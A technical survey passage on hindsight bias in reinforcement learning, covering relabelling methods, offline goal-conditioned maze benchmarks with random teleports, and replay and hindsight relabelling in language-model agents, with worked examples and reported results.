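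Blier and Ollivier's updates are correct on average, but their noise can still leave a network with badly wrong values most of the time. The method raises the estimate for the goal just achieved after every transition and relies on independently drawn goals to bring it back down. When Schramm and colleagues trained a network in a similar way, the estimates for achieved goals kept growing until a drawn goal happened to land close enough. The estimates then crashed to zero and began to grow again.

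### Wind and a blocked path

In the throwing task, a simulated arm on a mobile base throws a ball at a random target, with a 50% chance of wind that can blow the ball off course. USHER and hindsight replay learned at the same speed at first. Hindsight replay then fell behind and reached a success rate of 55%, while USHER reached 75%.

USHER learned the better policy in this task, but its value estimates were too low. Schramm and colleagues attribute the low estimates to the wind, which stays the same throughout an episode but is not part of the state. USHER's correction assumes the Markov property, which means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Here the next state also depends on the wind, so the proof does not apply.

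In the last test, a wheeled robot had to reach goals in an area with obstacles. An obstacle sometimes blocked a shortcut to the goal. In simulation, the robot trained with hindsight replay repeatedly drove into the obstacle and succeeded about 50% of the time. The robot trained with USHER hit the obstacle once, then went around it, and succeeded nearly every time.

On the physical robot, both methods always succeeded when the shortcut was open. When it was blocked, hindsight replay reached 4 of 10 goals and USHER reached 6 of 10. This difference is too small to show which method works better, because two methods that both had a true success rate of 50% would differ by at least two goals about half the time.

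The physical robot also did not use its sensors to choose actions. Schramm and colleagues ran the policy in simulation, recorded its actions and had the real robot repeat them, so the robot's success depended partly on how closely the simulation matched its movements. The simulated results are better evidence about the learned policies, but Schramm and colleagues did not report confidence intervals over five training runs for this robot, although they did for most other tasks.

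### How much of the bias the correction removes

Schramm and colleagues clip USHER's importance weights to the range from 1 ÷ (1 + c) to 1 + c. They got the best performance with c at about 0.3, which keeps every weight between 0.77 and 1.3. In the risky-jump example with k = 4, these limits would reduce the learned value only from 0.625 to 0.50, although the jump's true value is 0.25. With c = 1, the learned value would be 0.29. They likewise report that clipping causes negligible bias in most of their tasks when c is above 1.

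The setting that performs best may therefore leave some of the bias. USHER also gives the network both goals, which can reduce the bias even without weights. Comparing the full algorithm with ordinary hindsight replay does not show how much each change contributed.

The correction did not reduce performance on the deterministic Fetch tasks. USHER matched hindsight replay at reaching, pushing and sliding, and on FetchReach it clearly outperformed δ-DDPG and DDPG without relabelling. In Blier and Ollivier's own experiments, all the methods they compared learned FetchReach.

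USHER needs about 2.5 times as many neural-network evaluations per update as hindsight replay. Schramm and colleagues did not find this a problem because running the simulator and the policy took most of the time. The extra evaluations would matter more for an agent with a high replay ratio, because it spends more of its time on updates.

### Larger rewards for relabelled goals

Lanka and Wu tested ARCHER, which makes hindsight rewards larger than real ones, on two simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Finger, a similar arm flicks a spinner so that the spinner's tip lines up with a target. Each agent trained for 32,000 episodes of 50 steps, and the results are averages over five seeds.

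Lanka and Wu compared seven pairs of reward multipliers, including the equal weights of ordinary hindsight replay. When failures earned −1, agents learned fastest if the real penalties were larger than the hindsight penalties. Reversing the multipliers made learning slower than with ordinary hindsight replay. When successes earned +1, agents learned fastest with larger multipliers for hindsight rewards. In both cases, the better setting made hindsight rewards numerically higher than the real ones. They argue that a higher effective learning rate therefore cannot explain the improvement.

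ARCHER also learned faster with larger targets, with the "future" strategy at k = 4, or with a reward based on the distance to the target. Agents trained only on original transitions or only on relabelled ones did worse than agents trained on both.

These results provide little evidence about the bias that lucky outcomes cause, because each recorded action appears to have had only one possible result. The starting positions and targets were random, but the agent observed them before acting, and the buffer recorded its actions with the exploration noise included.

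In some experiments, ordinary hindsight replay eventually caught up with ARCHER. Lanka and Wu suggest that the bias fades as real and hindsight experiences become more alike. But more data does not remove the error from lucky outcomes, so the results fit a difference in learning speed better than a fading bias. Lanka and Wu measured only success rates, which cannot show whether ARCHER made the value estimates more accurate.

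### Multi-step relabelling

The multi-step method that Yang, Lyu and colleagues proposed in 2021 also addresses a different error, the off-policy bias that comes from detours in relabelled multi-step returns. According to *USHER*, the method balances this bias against the variance of the returns and does not attempt to correct hindsight bias.

Detours and luck can push a value estimate in opposite directions. Suppose an action has a 50% chance of reaching a goal immediately, but relabelling with k = 4 makes the chance look like 83%. If every recorded success includes a five-step detour and γ = 0.9, the average multi-step return is 0.83 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.49. This is close to the true value of 0.5 because the two errors nearly cancel. Removing only the detours would make the estimate less accurate. A test of a multi-step method in a random task therefore needs to measure the two errors separately.

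Another method from 2021, also abbreviated MHER, instead uses a learned model of the environment to generate new goals for relabelling. This is the MHER that Lei and colleagues include in their comparisons.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Lei and colleagues also tested hindsight methods on a version of FetchPush with random noise in the actions. Their method, GCHR, had the highest average success rate across the noise levels. Methods that only imitate relabelled actions were highly sensitive to noise. Lei and colleagues suggest that these methods are too optimistic when outcomes are random because they assume deterministic outcomes. The methods imitate an action that reached a relabelled goal by luck in the same way as one that reaches it reliably.

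GCHR's lead does not show that it avoids hindsight bias. Its critic also trains on a mixture of original and relabelled transitions, and Lei and colleagues compared success rates, not value errors. GCHR was already far ahead on ordinary FetchPush, with a success rate of 60.5% compared with 10.2% for DDPG with relabelling. Showing that it tolerates noise better would require comparing how much each method's performance falls as the noise increases.

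Matthews and colleagues tested agents in Craftax, a game that creates a new world for every episode and shows the agent only part of it. The full game has 512 goals, such as collecting coal or standing next to a particular creature. Their method, LEO, uses a network that outputs values for all the goals at once. After each transition, LEO updates the values for every goal, not just those the agent reached in that episode.

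Pairing every transition with every goal, whatever happened next, should avoid hindsight bias. This follows from the general formula, because a goal is then no more likely to appear after a lucky outcome than after an unlucky one. In the jump example, every failed jump would count as a failure to reach G, and the learned value would settle at the correct 0.25.

In the full Craftax game, hindsight replay only slightly improved the success rate of PQN, a form of Q-learning, while LEO improved it much more. In Craftax-Classic, a simpler version with 136 goals, LEO did worse than PQN with hindsight replay. Matthews and colleagues ran five seeds and chose the best hindsight strategy for the comparison.

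These results cannot show how much hindsight bias contributed. LEO also learns about far more goals from each transition, which could explain its advantage in the full game. In the simpler game, its network had to represent all the goals at once, which may have outweighed any benefit from unbiased targets.

LEO's Q-values also frequently diverged, a separate problem from hindsight bias, until Matthews and colleagues limited them to between 0 and 1, the range of possible returns. They applied the same limit to all the PQN agents. The limit stops values from growing without bound but would not remove hindsight bias, since an estimate of 0.625 for a jump worth 0.25 is still within the range.

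Matthews and colleagues also compared LEO with hindsight replay in two mazes where a simulated four-legged robot had to reach a target. LEO did best in the smaller maze, but SAC with hindsight replay did about as well in the larger one.

### How close practical tasks are to deterministic

None of these papers measures how often people use relabelling in tasks where chance events matter, but their choice of tasks suggests that much of the research uses nearly deterministic ones. The Fetch and hand tasks, Reacher, Finger and the ant mazes all simulate physics with little or no randomness once the agent has observed the state. Blier and Ollivier also say that many standard control and robotics environments are deterministic. In most cases, researchers had to add noise, wind or a freeze action to make the bias visible.

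This claim applies only to benchmarks. Physical robots face more uncertainty because wheels slip, objects move unexpectedly and sensors miss details that affect the result of an action. The size of the bias depends on how unreliable the action is. The table applies the formula from the jump example, with the same commanded goal in every episode.

| True chance of success | Learned chance with k = 4 | Learned chance with k = 8 |
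|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 97.8% | 98.8% |
| 50% | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| 25% | 62.5% | 75.0% |

An error of less than one percentage point will rarely change which action the agent chooses. But the agent can choose wrongly even when an action is fairly reliable, if a safer alternative takes only slightly longer. Suppose a shortcut succeeds 90% of the time, reaching the goal earns 1 and γ = 0.98. The agent should accept a detour of up to five steps to avoid the risk. With k = 4, relabelling makes the shortcut look 97.8% reliable, so the agent would accept a detour of only one step. It would therefore take an unnecessary 10% risk of failure whenever the safe route was two to five steps longer.

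## Offline benchmarks that separate luck from skill

An agent that learns to reach goals from a fixed buffer can suffer from both extrapolation error and hindsight bias. Most earlier benchmarks for such agents could not reveal hindsight bias because their tasks were deterministic. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) provides 85 datasets for this kind of learning, including some from mazes where the agent can take either a shortcut that works only by chance or a reliable route.

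### Mazes with random exits

The teleport maze is the same size as OGBench's ordinary "large" maze, but it contains two black holes. An agent that enters either one comes out at one of three exits with equal probability, and one of those exits is a dead end.

Suppose the goal is next to exit A. A third of the recorded entries into a black hole come out at exit A, and these records contain a much shorter route to the goal than any walk through the maze. An agent that learns to rely on this route reaches exit A a third of the time. If it can walk back from the other open exit and try again, its chance of success p satisfies p = 1/3 + p/3, so p is 50%. An agent that walks around the black holes can succeed almost every time.

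The agent is either a point that moves in two dimensions or the "ant", a simulated four-legged robot. Park and colleagues recorded three kinds of data. The "navigate" data contains long trips between random goals, and the "stitch" data contains trips of at most four maze cells, which the agent must combine into longer routes. The "explore" data, available only for the ant, contains noisy movement in random directions.

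### How an expectile can reward luck

Besides relabelling, these mazes test another source of optimism, found in a simpler version of implicit Q-learning (IQL) that has no Q-values. This version learns a value V(s) for each state by expectile regression directly on the recorded targets r + γV(s′). A target can be high because the agent chose well or because it was lucky, and this version does not separate the two cases.

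Take the risky jump again, which earns 1 with probability 0.25 and otherwise nothing. With an expectile of 0.9, which is the nine-to-one weighting of the earlier examples, the estimate u settles where

0.9 × 0.25 × (1 − u) = 0.1 × 0.75 × u

This gives u = 0.75, three times the true value. Relabelling with k = 8 produced the same number earlier, because it also gives each success nine times the weight of a failure. If an agent uses both methods, the weights multiply. With k = 4 and an expectile of 0.9, each success counts 45 times as much as a failure, and the jump's learned value is 0.94.

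Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, identified this problem with "lucky" samples and designed IQL to avoid it. IQL works in two stages:

1. It learns Q(s, a) with ordinary squared loss, which averages over the possible results of each action.
2. It learns V(s) as an expectile of these Q-values, so the extra weight goes to better actions and not to luckier results.

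Suppose half the records in a state are jumps and the other half follow the safe route, which is worth 0.59. IQL first estimates the jump's value at 0.25, then takes an expectile of the two action values, which gives 0.56. The version without actions values the state at 0.71, more than either action is worth. Raising the expectile towards 1 moves IQL's estimate towards 0.59, the value of the best recorded action, but moves the estimate without actions towards 1, the luckiest recorded result. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that IQL's state value cannot exceed the optimal value of the best recorded action if the method fits its targets exactly.

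The three sources of optimism have different remedies.

| Source of optimism | Requires chance events? | A remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation error | No | Use only recorded actions in the targets |
| Hindsight bias | Yes | Choose goals independently of the outcome, or reweight the samples |
| Expectile without actions | Yes | Average the results of each action before taking the expectile |

Removing one source of bias can leave others. Park and colleagues describe their goal-conditioned version of IQL as unbiased in random environments, but that claim applies only to its use of the expectile. In value training, 50% of the goals are states reached later in the same episode, 30% are random states from the dataset and 20% are the current state. The later states depend on which exit the agent came out of, so hindsight bias remains.

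Suppose a tenth of the states visited after exit A lie near the goal, compared with none after the other exits and 1% of random states. Among the training samples with a goal in that area, the black hole then appears to lead to exit A 90% of the time, although the true figure is 33%.

### Six methods in matched mazes

OGBench includes results for six methods:

- GCBC imitates recorded actions, using a state reached later in the episode as the goal.
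- GCIVL learns state values with an expectile of 0.9 and no Q-values.
- GCIQL is the goal-conditioned version of IQL, also with an expectile of 0.9.
- QRL, or quasimetric learning, estimates the number of steps between states.
- CRL learns which states tend to follow each action under the policy that recorded the data.
- HIQL learns state values like GCIVL, but with an expectile of 0.7. One policy chooses a nearby subgoal and another moves towards it.

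QRL makes the most optimistic assumption about chance. It gives each recorded step a length of 1 and requires the direct distance between two states to be no longer than any route through a third. If exit A is 20 steps from the goal, a black hole one step before exit A can be at most 21 steps from the goal. This limit would be correct if the agent could choose its exit.

CRL, by contrast, should not overestimate lucky exits. It uses relabelled goals as outcomes to predict and compares them with random states, so if an exit follows an action a third of the time, the estimate reflects that rate. However, CRL estimates what the data-collecting policy would achieve, which can be much less than what the best possible policy would achieve.

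The table gives success rates averaged over five goals and eight random seeds. In each cell, the first number is for the ordinary large maze and the second is for the teleport maze.

| Agent and data | GCBC | GCIVL | GCIQL | QRL | CRL | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, navigate | 29 → 25% | 45 → 45% | 34 → 24% | 86 → 4% | 39 → 24% | 58 → 18% |
| Point, stitch | 7 → 31% | 12 → 44% | 31 → 25% | 84 → 9% | 0 → 4% | 13 → 34% |
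| Ant, navigate | 24 → 26% | 16 → 39% | 34 → 35% | 75 → 35% | 83 → 53% | 91 → 42% |
| Ant, stitch | 3 → 31% | 18 → 39% | 7 → 17% | 18 → 24% | 11 → 31% | 67 → 36% |
| Ant, explore | 0 → 2% | 10 → 32% | 0 → 7% | 0 → 2% | 0 → 20% | 4 → 34% |

QRL's results in the point mazes are the clearest sign of harmful optimism. With stitch data, it scored 50% in OGBench's "giant" maze, where every other method scored 0%. The giant maze is twice the size of the teleport maze, where QRL scored 9%, so route length alone cannot explain the lower score.

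### Do optimistic methods fail?

Park and colleagues conclude that QRL and HIQL, which have no separate Q-function, do relatively worse with teleports, while CRL is generally robust. The results on the ant's navigate data fit this conclusion. HIQL lost 49 percentage points, QRL 40 and CRL 30.

But GCIVL is also optimistic in theory, and it had the best score in both point mazes with teleports. It beat GCIQL in all five teleport tasks in the table, although GCIQL averages over lucky and unlucky outcomes before applying the expectile. The strength of the expectile doesn't predict the ranking either. When the value function doesn't take actions as input and the chance of success is one in three, an expectile of 0.9 gives a value of 0.82 and an expectile of 0.7 gives 0.54. HIQL uses 0.7 and should therefore be less optimistic than GCIVL, which uses 0.9, yet HIQL did worse in both point mazes.

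One reason is that teleports can help a weak agent. Success rates were higher in the teleport maze in 18 of the 30 comparisons, because an agent that cannot find its way across a maze may still land near the goal by chance. With stitch data, GCIVL's success rates for the five goals were 34%, 41%, 50%, 50% and 48%, close to what an agent would achieve by entering a black hole and, at best, trying again after a bad exit. Its rise from 12% to 44% therefore does not mean that it handled randomness well, though the scores alone cannot confirm that it used this strategy.

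CRL's advantage also depends heavily on one goal. With the ant's navigate data, CRL reached that goal in 92% of attempts and each of the other four in 35% to 50%. It averaged 44% on those four, compared with about 38% for GCIVL and 36% for HIQL.

The methods also turn values into actions differently. GCIVL imitates recorded actions, giving more weight to those followed by a rise in value. This can favour lucky actions a second time, but it keeps the policy close to the data. In the point mazes, QRL and GCIQL mainly choose actions that score well under their learned values and imitate recorded actions only weakly. QRL also predicts the result of each action with a model that outputs a single next state, so it cannot represent three possible exits. Park and colleagues tuned these parts separately for each method and found results especially sensitive to them. A low score could therefore come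 from inaccurate values or from the way the policy uses them.

The results suggest that tempting random shortcuts are likely to lower the score of an optimistic method that can otherwise cross the maze, but may raise the score of one that cannot.

### Planning around path mirages

Bae, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, use the term "path mirage" for a route that looks reliable because a few recorded trips succeeded by luck. Their method, Branch-aware Graph Planning or BGP, builds a map of the places where recorded trips diverge:

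1. A neural network predicts the next five actions and states from each recorded state. Its uncertainty at each step, with later steps counting for less, gives the state a score.
2. BGP groups the highest-scoring states into clusters and picks a representative state from each as a landmark. It usually uses 50 to 100 landmarks.
3. It estimates distances between nearby landmarks from learned state values, then adds them along the shortest path to estimate the distance d to a distant goal. If no path exists, the distance is infinite.
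4. It assigns a cost to each move between landmarks by checking where recorded trips went next.
5. It finds the cheapest route, and an HIQL policy follows it from landmark to landmark.

For a move from landmark i to landmark j, with goal g, the cost is

cost = average of max(0, d(k, g) − d(i, g))

The average covers the places k that recorded trips reached after j. Suppose i is 10 steps from the goal and j is at a black hole with three exits, one 3 steps from the goal, one 12 steps from the goal and one at a dead end. The three terms are 0, 2 and infinity, so BGP removes the move. If the third exit were 15 steps from the goal, the cost would be (0 + 2 + 5) ÷ 3 ≈ 2.3. An ordinary shortest-path planner would count only the exit 3 steps from the goal and choose the black hole in both cases.

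BGP also trains its values and policy on short segments of each trip, with goals taken from the same segment. This limits how far an error can spread through bootstrapping.

In the ant's teleport mazes, BGP succeeded in 90% of attempts with navigate data, 92% with stitch data and 93% with explore data. The best of OGBench's six methods reached 53%, 39% and 34%. In the point mazes, BGP reached 99% and 98%, compared with 45% and 44% for the best OGBench method. These results are averages over five seeds, using the best settings from a search.

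BGP's scores also show how far the earlier methods were from the best possible performance. If reaching even one of the five goals had required a one-in-three risk of the dead end, no method could have averaged more than about 93%. BGP scored higher than that in the point mazes, which implies that the agent could reach every goal with less risk.

Bae and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of BGP and averaged the results over the ant's navigate and stitch data.

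| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 91.2% |
| Uncertainty over one step instead of five | 86.7% |
| No training on short segments | 84.4% |
| Random landmarks | 69.4% |
| Distances taken directly from the value function | 46.8% |
| Ordinary costs between landmarks | 44.3% |

The last comparison is better evidence about luck than the OGBench rankings because it changes only how the planner counts the places a move can lead to. With ordinary costs, the success rate fell to about the level of earlier methods, and the planner chose routes through black holes that succeeded only about 33% of the time.

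Another experiment varied the number of black holes from zero to four, with new data collected for each version using the same procedure and random seed. With navigate data, HIQL performed well without black holes but much worse as their number rose, while BGP's success rate stayed high. With stitch data, HIQL could not reach the goals without black holes but succeeded about a third of the time with them. The stitch result confirms that random teleports can raise a weak agent's score.

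BGP also reached 99% in the giant point maze with stitch data, where HIQL scored 0%. That maze has no teleports, so avoiding unreliable exits does not account for all of BGP's advantage. Dividing a long route into short ones probably explains much of the gain there.

BGP's values also remain optimistic, because it learns them with the same kind of action-free expectile and from goals reached later in the same segment. Its distance estimates can still include a lucky shortcut, and the planner avoids the shortcut only because it checks the other recorded exits. Bae and colleagues report success rates but not value errors, so how much optimism remains is unknown.

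The cost formula can also make the agent too cautious. A single recorded branch to a dead end makes the cost infinite, whether the agent would reach it one time in three or one in a thousand. The uncertainty score also mixes random outcomes with the choices of whoever recorded the data. A junction where half the trips turned left and half turned right looks uncertain, even though the agent can choose which way to turn.

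### Imitating lucky episodes

Some methods don't estimate values. They train a policy to predict the action taken in episodes with a given return, then condition it on a high return. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) explains why this can fail when results depend on chance.

Suppose a buffer contains 100 jumps and 100 trips along the safe route. Of the jumps, 25 earned 1 and 75 earned nothing, while every safe trip had a discounted return of 0.59. If the user asks for a return of 1, the only matching episodes are the 25 successful jumps, so the policy always jumps and earns 0.25 on average. If the user asks for 0.59, the policy takes the safe route and earns 0.59.

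Imitating episodes that reached a goal causes a milder form of the same problem. In the same buffer, 25 jumps and 100 safe trips reached the goal, so the policy jumps 20% of the time and succeeds in 85% of attempts. If the buffer contained 900 jumps and 100 safe trips, 225 successful jumps would outnumber the safe trips. The policy would jump 69% of the time and succeed in only 48% of attempts, although the safe route always works. More data with the same mixture of actions would not change these rates.

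Goal-conditioned behavioral cloning (GCBC) chooses each action in proportion to both how often it appears in the data and how often it succeeded. It can therefore choose a common but unreliable action more often than a rare, reliable one, even though it doesn't overestimate any value. This may partly explain why GCBC scored no more than 31% in the teleport mazes.

Paster and colleagues address this problem by conditioning the policy only on what the agent can control. Their method, ESPER, groups episodes so that an episode's group carries information about the agent's behaviour but not about how chance events turned out. It then replaces each episode's return with the average for its group. In the example, all the jumps would receive a return of 0.25 and all the safe trips 0.59. A policy conditioned on the highest available return would then take the safe route.

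ESPER learns to group trajectories by penalising any grouping that helps a second network predict the next state when that network is already given the current state and action. Relabelled goals cause no hindsight bias if they also add nothing to this prediction. IQL's Q-function uses a related idea, averaging the results of each action before actions are compared.

Both approaches need enough comparable records to form a reliable average. If a group contains only one episode, its average is that episode's return, including all of its luck. Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on tasks including the puzzle game 2048 and Connect Four against a partly random opponent. ESPER achieved returns much closer to the requested returns than policies conditioned on individual episodes' returns did.

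## Replay and hindsight relabelling in language-model agents

Language-model agents also learn from stored attempts, and some relabel their failures. Most of these methods don't train Q-values, so they don't bootstrap or take a max over noisy estimates. But an agent that learns more from lucky outcomes than from unlucky ones can still become biased. The bias appears in the advantage assigned to an attempt, in how often the model repeats an action, or in a written lesson that the agent reads before its next task.

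### Replaying correct answers

Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, trains models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several attempts at the same question. Each attempt gets a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and its advantage is that reward minus the group's average. If two of eight attempts are correct, those two each have an advantage of 0.75 and the others each have −0.25. Training makes the attempts with positive advantages more likely and then discards all eight.

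Zhan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ExGRPO*, keep the correct attempts for reuse:

1. The buffer stores every correct attempt at a question that the model solves only some of the time. Once all attempts at a question succeed, the question leaves the buffer.
2. Stored questions fill half of each training batch. Questions with a success rate near 50% have the best chance of selection.
3. For each question, the method picks the stored attempt with the lowest entropy, meaning the one whose words the current model is most certain of on average.
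4. This attempt joins seven new ones in a group of eight, and the advantages follow as usual.

An older version of the model wrote the stored attempt, so the update from it needs an importance weight, which is the attempt's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the older one. Zhan and colleagues prove that with exact weights, a replayed attempt contributes the same update on average as a fresh one. The proof assumes the replayed attempt is an ordinary sample from the older model, but the buffer violates this assumption in two ways.

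Storing only successes changes the size of the average update. Suppose the model solves a question with probability p and has not changed since it wrote the stored attempt, so the weight is 1. The replayed attempt is always correct, and its average effect is (1 − p) ÷ p times that of a fresh attempt, which is three times as large when p = 0.25 and a third as large when p = 0.75. The direction stays correct because each way of solving the question appears among the successes in proportion to how often it worked.

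Choosing the lowest-entropy attempt can also change the direction. Suppose the buffer holds two correct solutions that the model writes equally often. Replay always picks the one with lower entropy, and a weight of 1 doesn't correct for this. The model learns to prefer that solution, although both earn the same reward.

The weights are not exact either. To limit extreme values, Zhan and colleagues replace each weight w with w ÷ (w + 0.1), which turns 0.01 into 0.09 and 1 into 0.91 and keeps every weight below 1. They acknowledge that this adds bias. GRPO's usual clipping would also make the weights inexact, but they drop it for replayed attempts. The training objective also gives each word its own probability ratio, whereas the theorem multiplies the ratios of all the words in an attempt.

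Across six comparisons on models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the method still raised scores over training without replay, by an average of 3.5 points on mathematics and 7.6 on general reasoning. Much of the general-reasoning gain came from Llama-3.1 8B, which scored 1.2 when ordinary training collapsed and 30.8 with replay. In the other five comparisons, the average gain on general reasoning was 3.2 points.

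The table shows how the average mathematics score of a 7-billion-parameter model changed when Zhan and colleagues varied one part of the method at a time.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| No replay | 45.3 |
| Full method | 48.3 |
| No importance weights | 47.1 |
| No preference for medium-difficulty questions | 46.7 |
| Random stored attempt | 46.3 |
| Highest-entropy stored attempt | 46.0 |
| Stored questions in 75% of the batch | 44.8 |
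| No reshaping of the weights | 41.2 |

Importance weights added 1.2 points, and replay without them still scored higher than no replay. The reshaping, which makes the update more biased, added 7.1 points. Zhan and colleagues attribute its benefit to keeping the model's answers varied. They don't report how much scores vary between training runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

Luck enters this kind of training through the model's own sampling, since the checker always gives the same text the same reward. A model can reach a correct answer by guessing, and the buffer then stores the guess. Zhan and colleagues used a second language model to judge the reasoning behind correct answers and found that sound reasoning tended to have lower entropy. They also describe a "snowball effect", in which replaying high-entropy successes taught models to put invalid blocks of code into their solutions.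 This resembles Lin's agent that replays one lucky escape from a penalty until the dangerous action looks safe. For Llama-3.1 8B, however, they credit early "lucky hits" with preventing the collapse. These observations suggest that replaying lucky successes can help or harm training, but they do not isolate its effect.

### Giving a failed attempt a new task

In a grid, a program can read the achieved goal from the agent's final position. When the goal is a written instruction, a language model has to work out which task a failed attempt accomplished, and it may get this wrong. Most checks in this research therefore test whether the new label is accurate.

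Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, describes an agent that compares seven suppliers and finds one just above its price limit. The agent has failed, but its record is a good demonstration of how to compare suppliers. AgentHER first discards failures with serious reasoning errors. One language model then summarises what the agent achieved and writes a task that the record satisfies. A second model, from a different developer, checks that the record satisfies the new task. The pair normally enters the training set only if both models are confident enough, but a fallback rule admits some pairs on the first model's judgement alone. The agent's model then learns to imitate the accepted attempts.

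Ding tested four models on web-browsing tasks from WebArena and on ToolBench, where agents call software tools. Training on relabelled failures as well as successes raised success rates on held-out tasks by 7.6 to 11.4 percentage points over training on successes alone. The results are averages over three seeds. Human raters judged 97.1% of the new labels correct on WebArena and 96.0% on ToolBench.

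Hindsight bias can occur even when every label is accurate. Suppose a web form times out on 75% of submissions. An agent submits it successfully while working on another task, and the attempt is relabelled "submit the form". The label is correct, but the attempts that timed out receive other labels, so the training set contains only submissions that worked. The model learns to rely on the form for the same reason that imitating lucky episodes teaches an agent to jump. Ding also proves that a perfect judge would accept only valid demonstrations, but a demonstration is valid if the attempt satisfied its new task, regardless of how often the same actions would succeed again.

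*Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (Hu, Van Durme and colleagues, 2025) introduces ECHO, a method that rewrites the attempt as well as the goal. ECHO adds text to the model's memory and leaves its weights unchanged. After each attempt, the model names goals the agent could have reached and writes a short list of steps for each. In one case, an agent failed to pick up a grey key but had seen a grey star on the way, so ECHO stored directions to the star. If the memory already contains steps for a goal, ECHO keeps the shorter version.

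In a four-room grid world where the agent had to find objects, ECHO raised the average reward by 80% over the same agent without memory. In a second test, the agent answered questions by asking simulated colleagues for information. ECHO saved about 1.6 messages per question, but Reflexion, an older method that stores general notes on what went wrong, gave slightly more accurate answers.

The agent never carried out the rewritten steps, so relying on them poses a risk similar to extrapolation error. Hu and colleagues checked 40 lists of steps by giving them to the agent, which reached the goal in 34 cases. Only two of the six failures were caused by impossible steps. In the other four, the agent departed from the instructions. Everything in the grid started in the same place each time, so the test showed whether the steps were feasible but couldn't show whether their success depended on luck.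 In a task with chance events, the preference for shorter lists could replace a reliable route with a lucky shortcut, such as a black hole in the teleport maze.

Running the agent again on a relabelled task can reveal that its first success was luck. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues, 2025) includes such reruns in a method for building a library of written procedures, and roughly half of the original failures become passes. An approach that works one time in four would pass only a quarter of reruns, even if it had worked the first time. But a rerun can also fail because the task was badly written or the agent made different choices, so the pass rate does not measure hindsight bias.

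### Relabelling robot attempts with language

*Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies relabelling to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The robot makes eight attempts at each instruction, which GRPO compares. If the group's average reward is below 0.8, a vision-language model watches a video of one failed attempt and writes an instruction that matches what the robot did. It can also label the attempt as containing nothing of interest. The same model then scores all eight attempts against the new instruction.

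Scoring the whole group on the new task limits hindsight bias because it keeps the attempts that failed. Suppose each of eight attempts has a 25% chance of dropping a roll of tape into a bowl, and the model writes "put the tape in the bowl" after watching one that did. That attempt is certain to count as a success, but the other seven still have a 25% chance each, so the group's expected success rate is (1 + 7 × 0.25) ÷ 8 = 34%. Relabelling only the chosen attempt would give 100%. In this example, leaving that attempt out of the group would remove the remaining error.

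The robot was following the original instruction when it acted, so the update also needs importance weights. The exact correction multiplies the probability ratios for all steps up to the current one. In the experiments, the median product was about 2 × 10⁻¹², and about one in six was small enough to be rounded to zero. The exact correction did worse than GRPO without relabelling, another case of noisy weights doing more harm than the bias they remove. Xu and colleagues instead use only the current step's ratio and accept a small bias.

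On simulated tasks whose instructions differed from those in the robot's demonstrations, relabelling matched GRPO's best level after 6 training steps, while GRPO alone took about 30, averaged over four seeds. A physical robot arm also learned to put a green container in a bowl, which it had never managed before. After 160 attempts, its success rate was 56% with relabelling and 22% with GRPO alone.

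Further tests showed that the content of the labels mattered. Random rewards, paraphrases of the original instruction and new scores without new instructions brought little improvement. When Xu and colleagues shuffled the new instructions between groups, success at closing a microwave fell from 94% to 0%. They also varied the randomness in the robot's choice of actions, but that does not test what happens when the same action has different results.

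The gains from all these methods show that relabelled failures can be useful training data for language-model agents. They do not show whether hindsight bias is present, because the checks do not distinguish actions that succeed reliably from actions that succeeded once by chance.

### Lessons written after good and bad luck

Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested the effect of chance outcomes directly. The study used 256 invented tasks, each with two tools that did the same job at the same cost. The log for each task showed that the better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its past runs and the worse tool in 50% to 70%. The experiment had three steps:

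1. A scripted run used one of the tools and either succeeded or failed. The experimenter assigned the outcome, so it revealed nothing about the quality of the decision.
2. A language model wrote a lesson from that run. It followed the instructions of ReasoningBank, a published memory system that has one set of instructions for successes and another for failures.
3. A new session of the same model read the log, the result of the previous run and one memory item, then named the tool it would use first.

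Nakayashiki fixed and published the plan before the main experiment and collected 90,084 valid answers from 11 models. The table shows how often the models named the worse tool.

| Previous run | With the lesson from that run | With a lesson from the opposite outcome | With an irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better tool failed | 11.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Better tool succeeded | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
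| Worse tool succeeded | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Worse tool failed | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

After an unlucky failure, the lesson made models far more likely to abandon the better tool, although the log contained little evidence for switching. In one sample task, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the worse one in 145 of 240. One more failure would lower the better tool's success rate only from 84.2% to 83.8%. The lesson also contained no new observation, since the model already had the result of the previous run.

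Not all of these switches were clear mistakes. In half of the tasks, the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events, and the lesson's effect was 4.2 percentage points. In the other half, the effect was 18.1 points, but switching could be reasonable there because the tool might have just broken. The 4.2-point effect is therefore better evidence of error.

The models differed widely. After an unlucky failure, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool in 39.1% of cases when given the lesson and 4.3% when given the irrelevant note. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the rates were 27.7% and 0%. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in this comparison. Each model read lessons it had written itself, so the differences could come from how the models wrote lessons, how they used them, or both.

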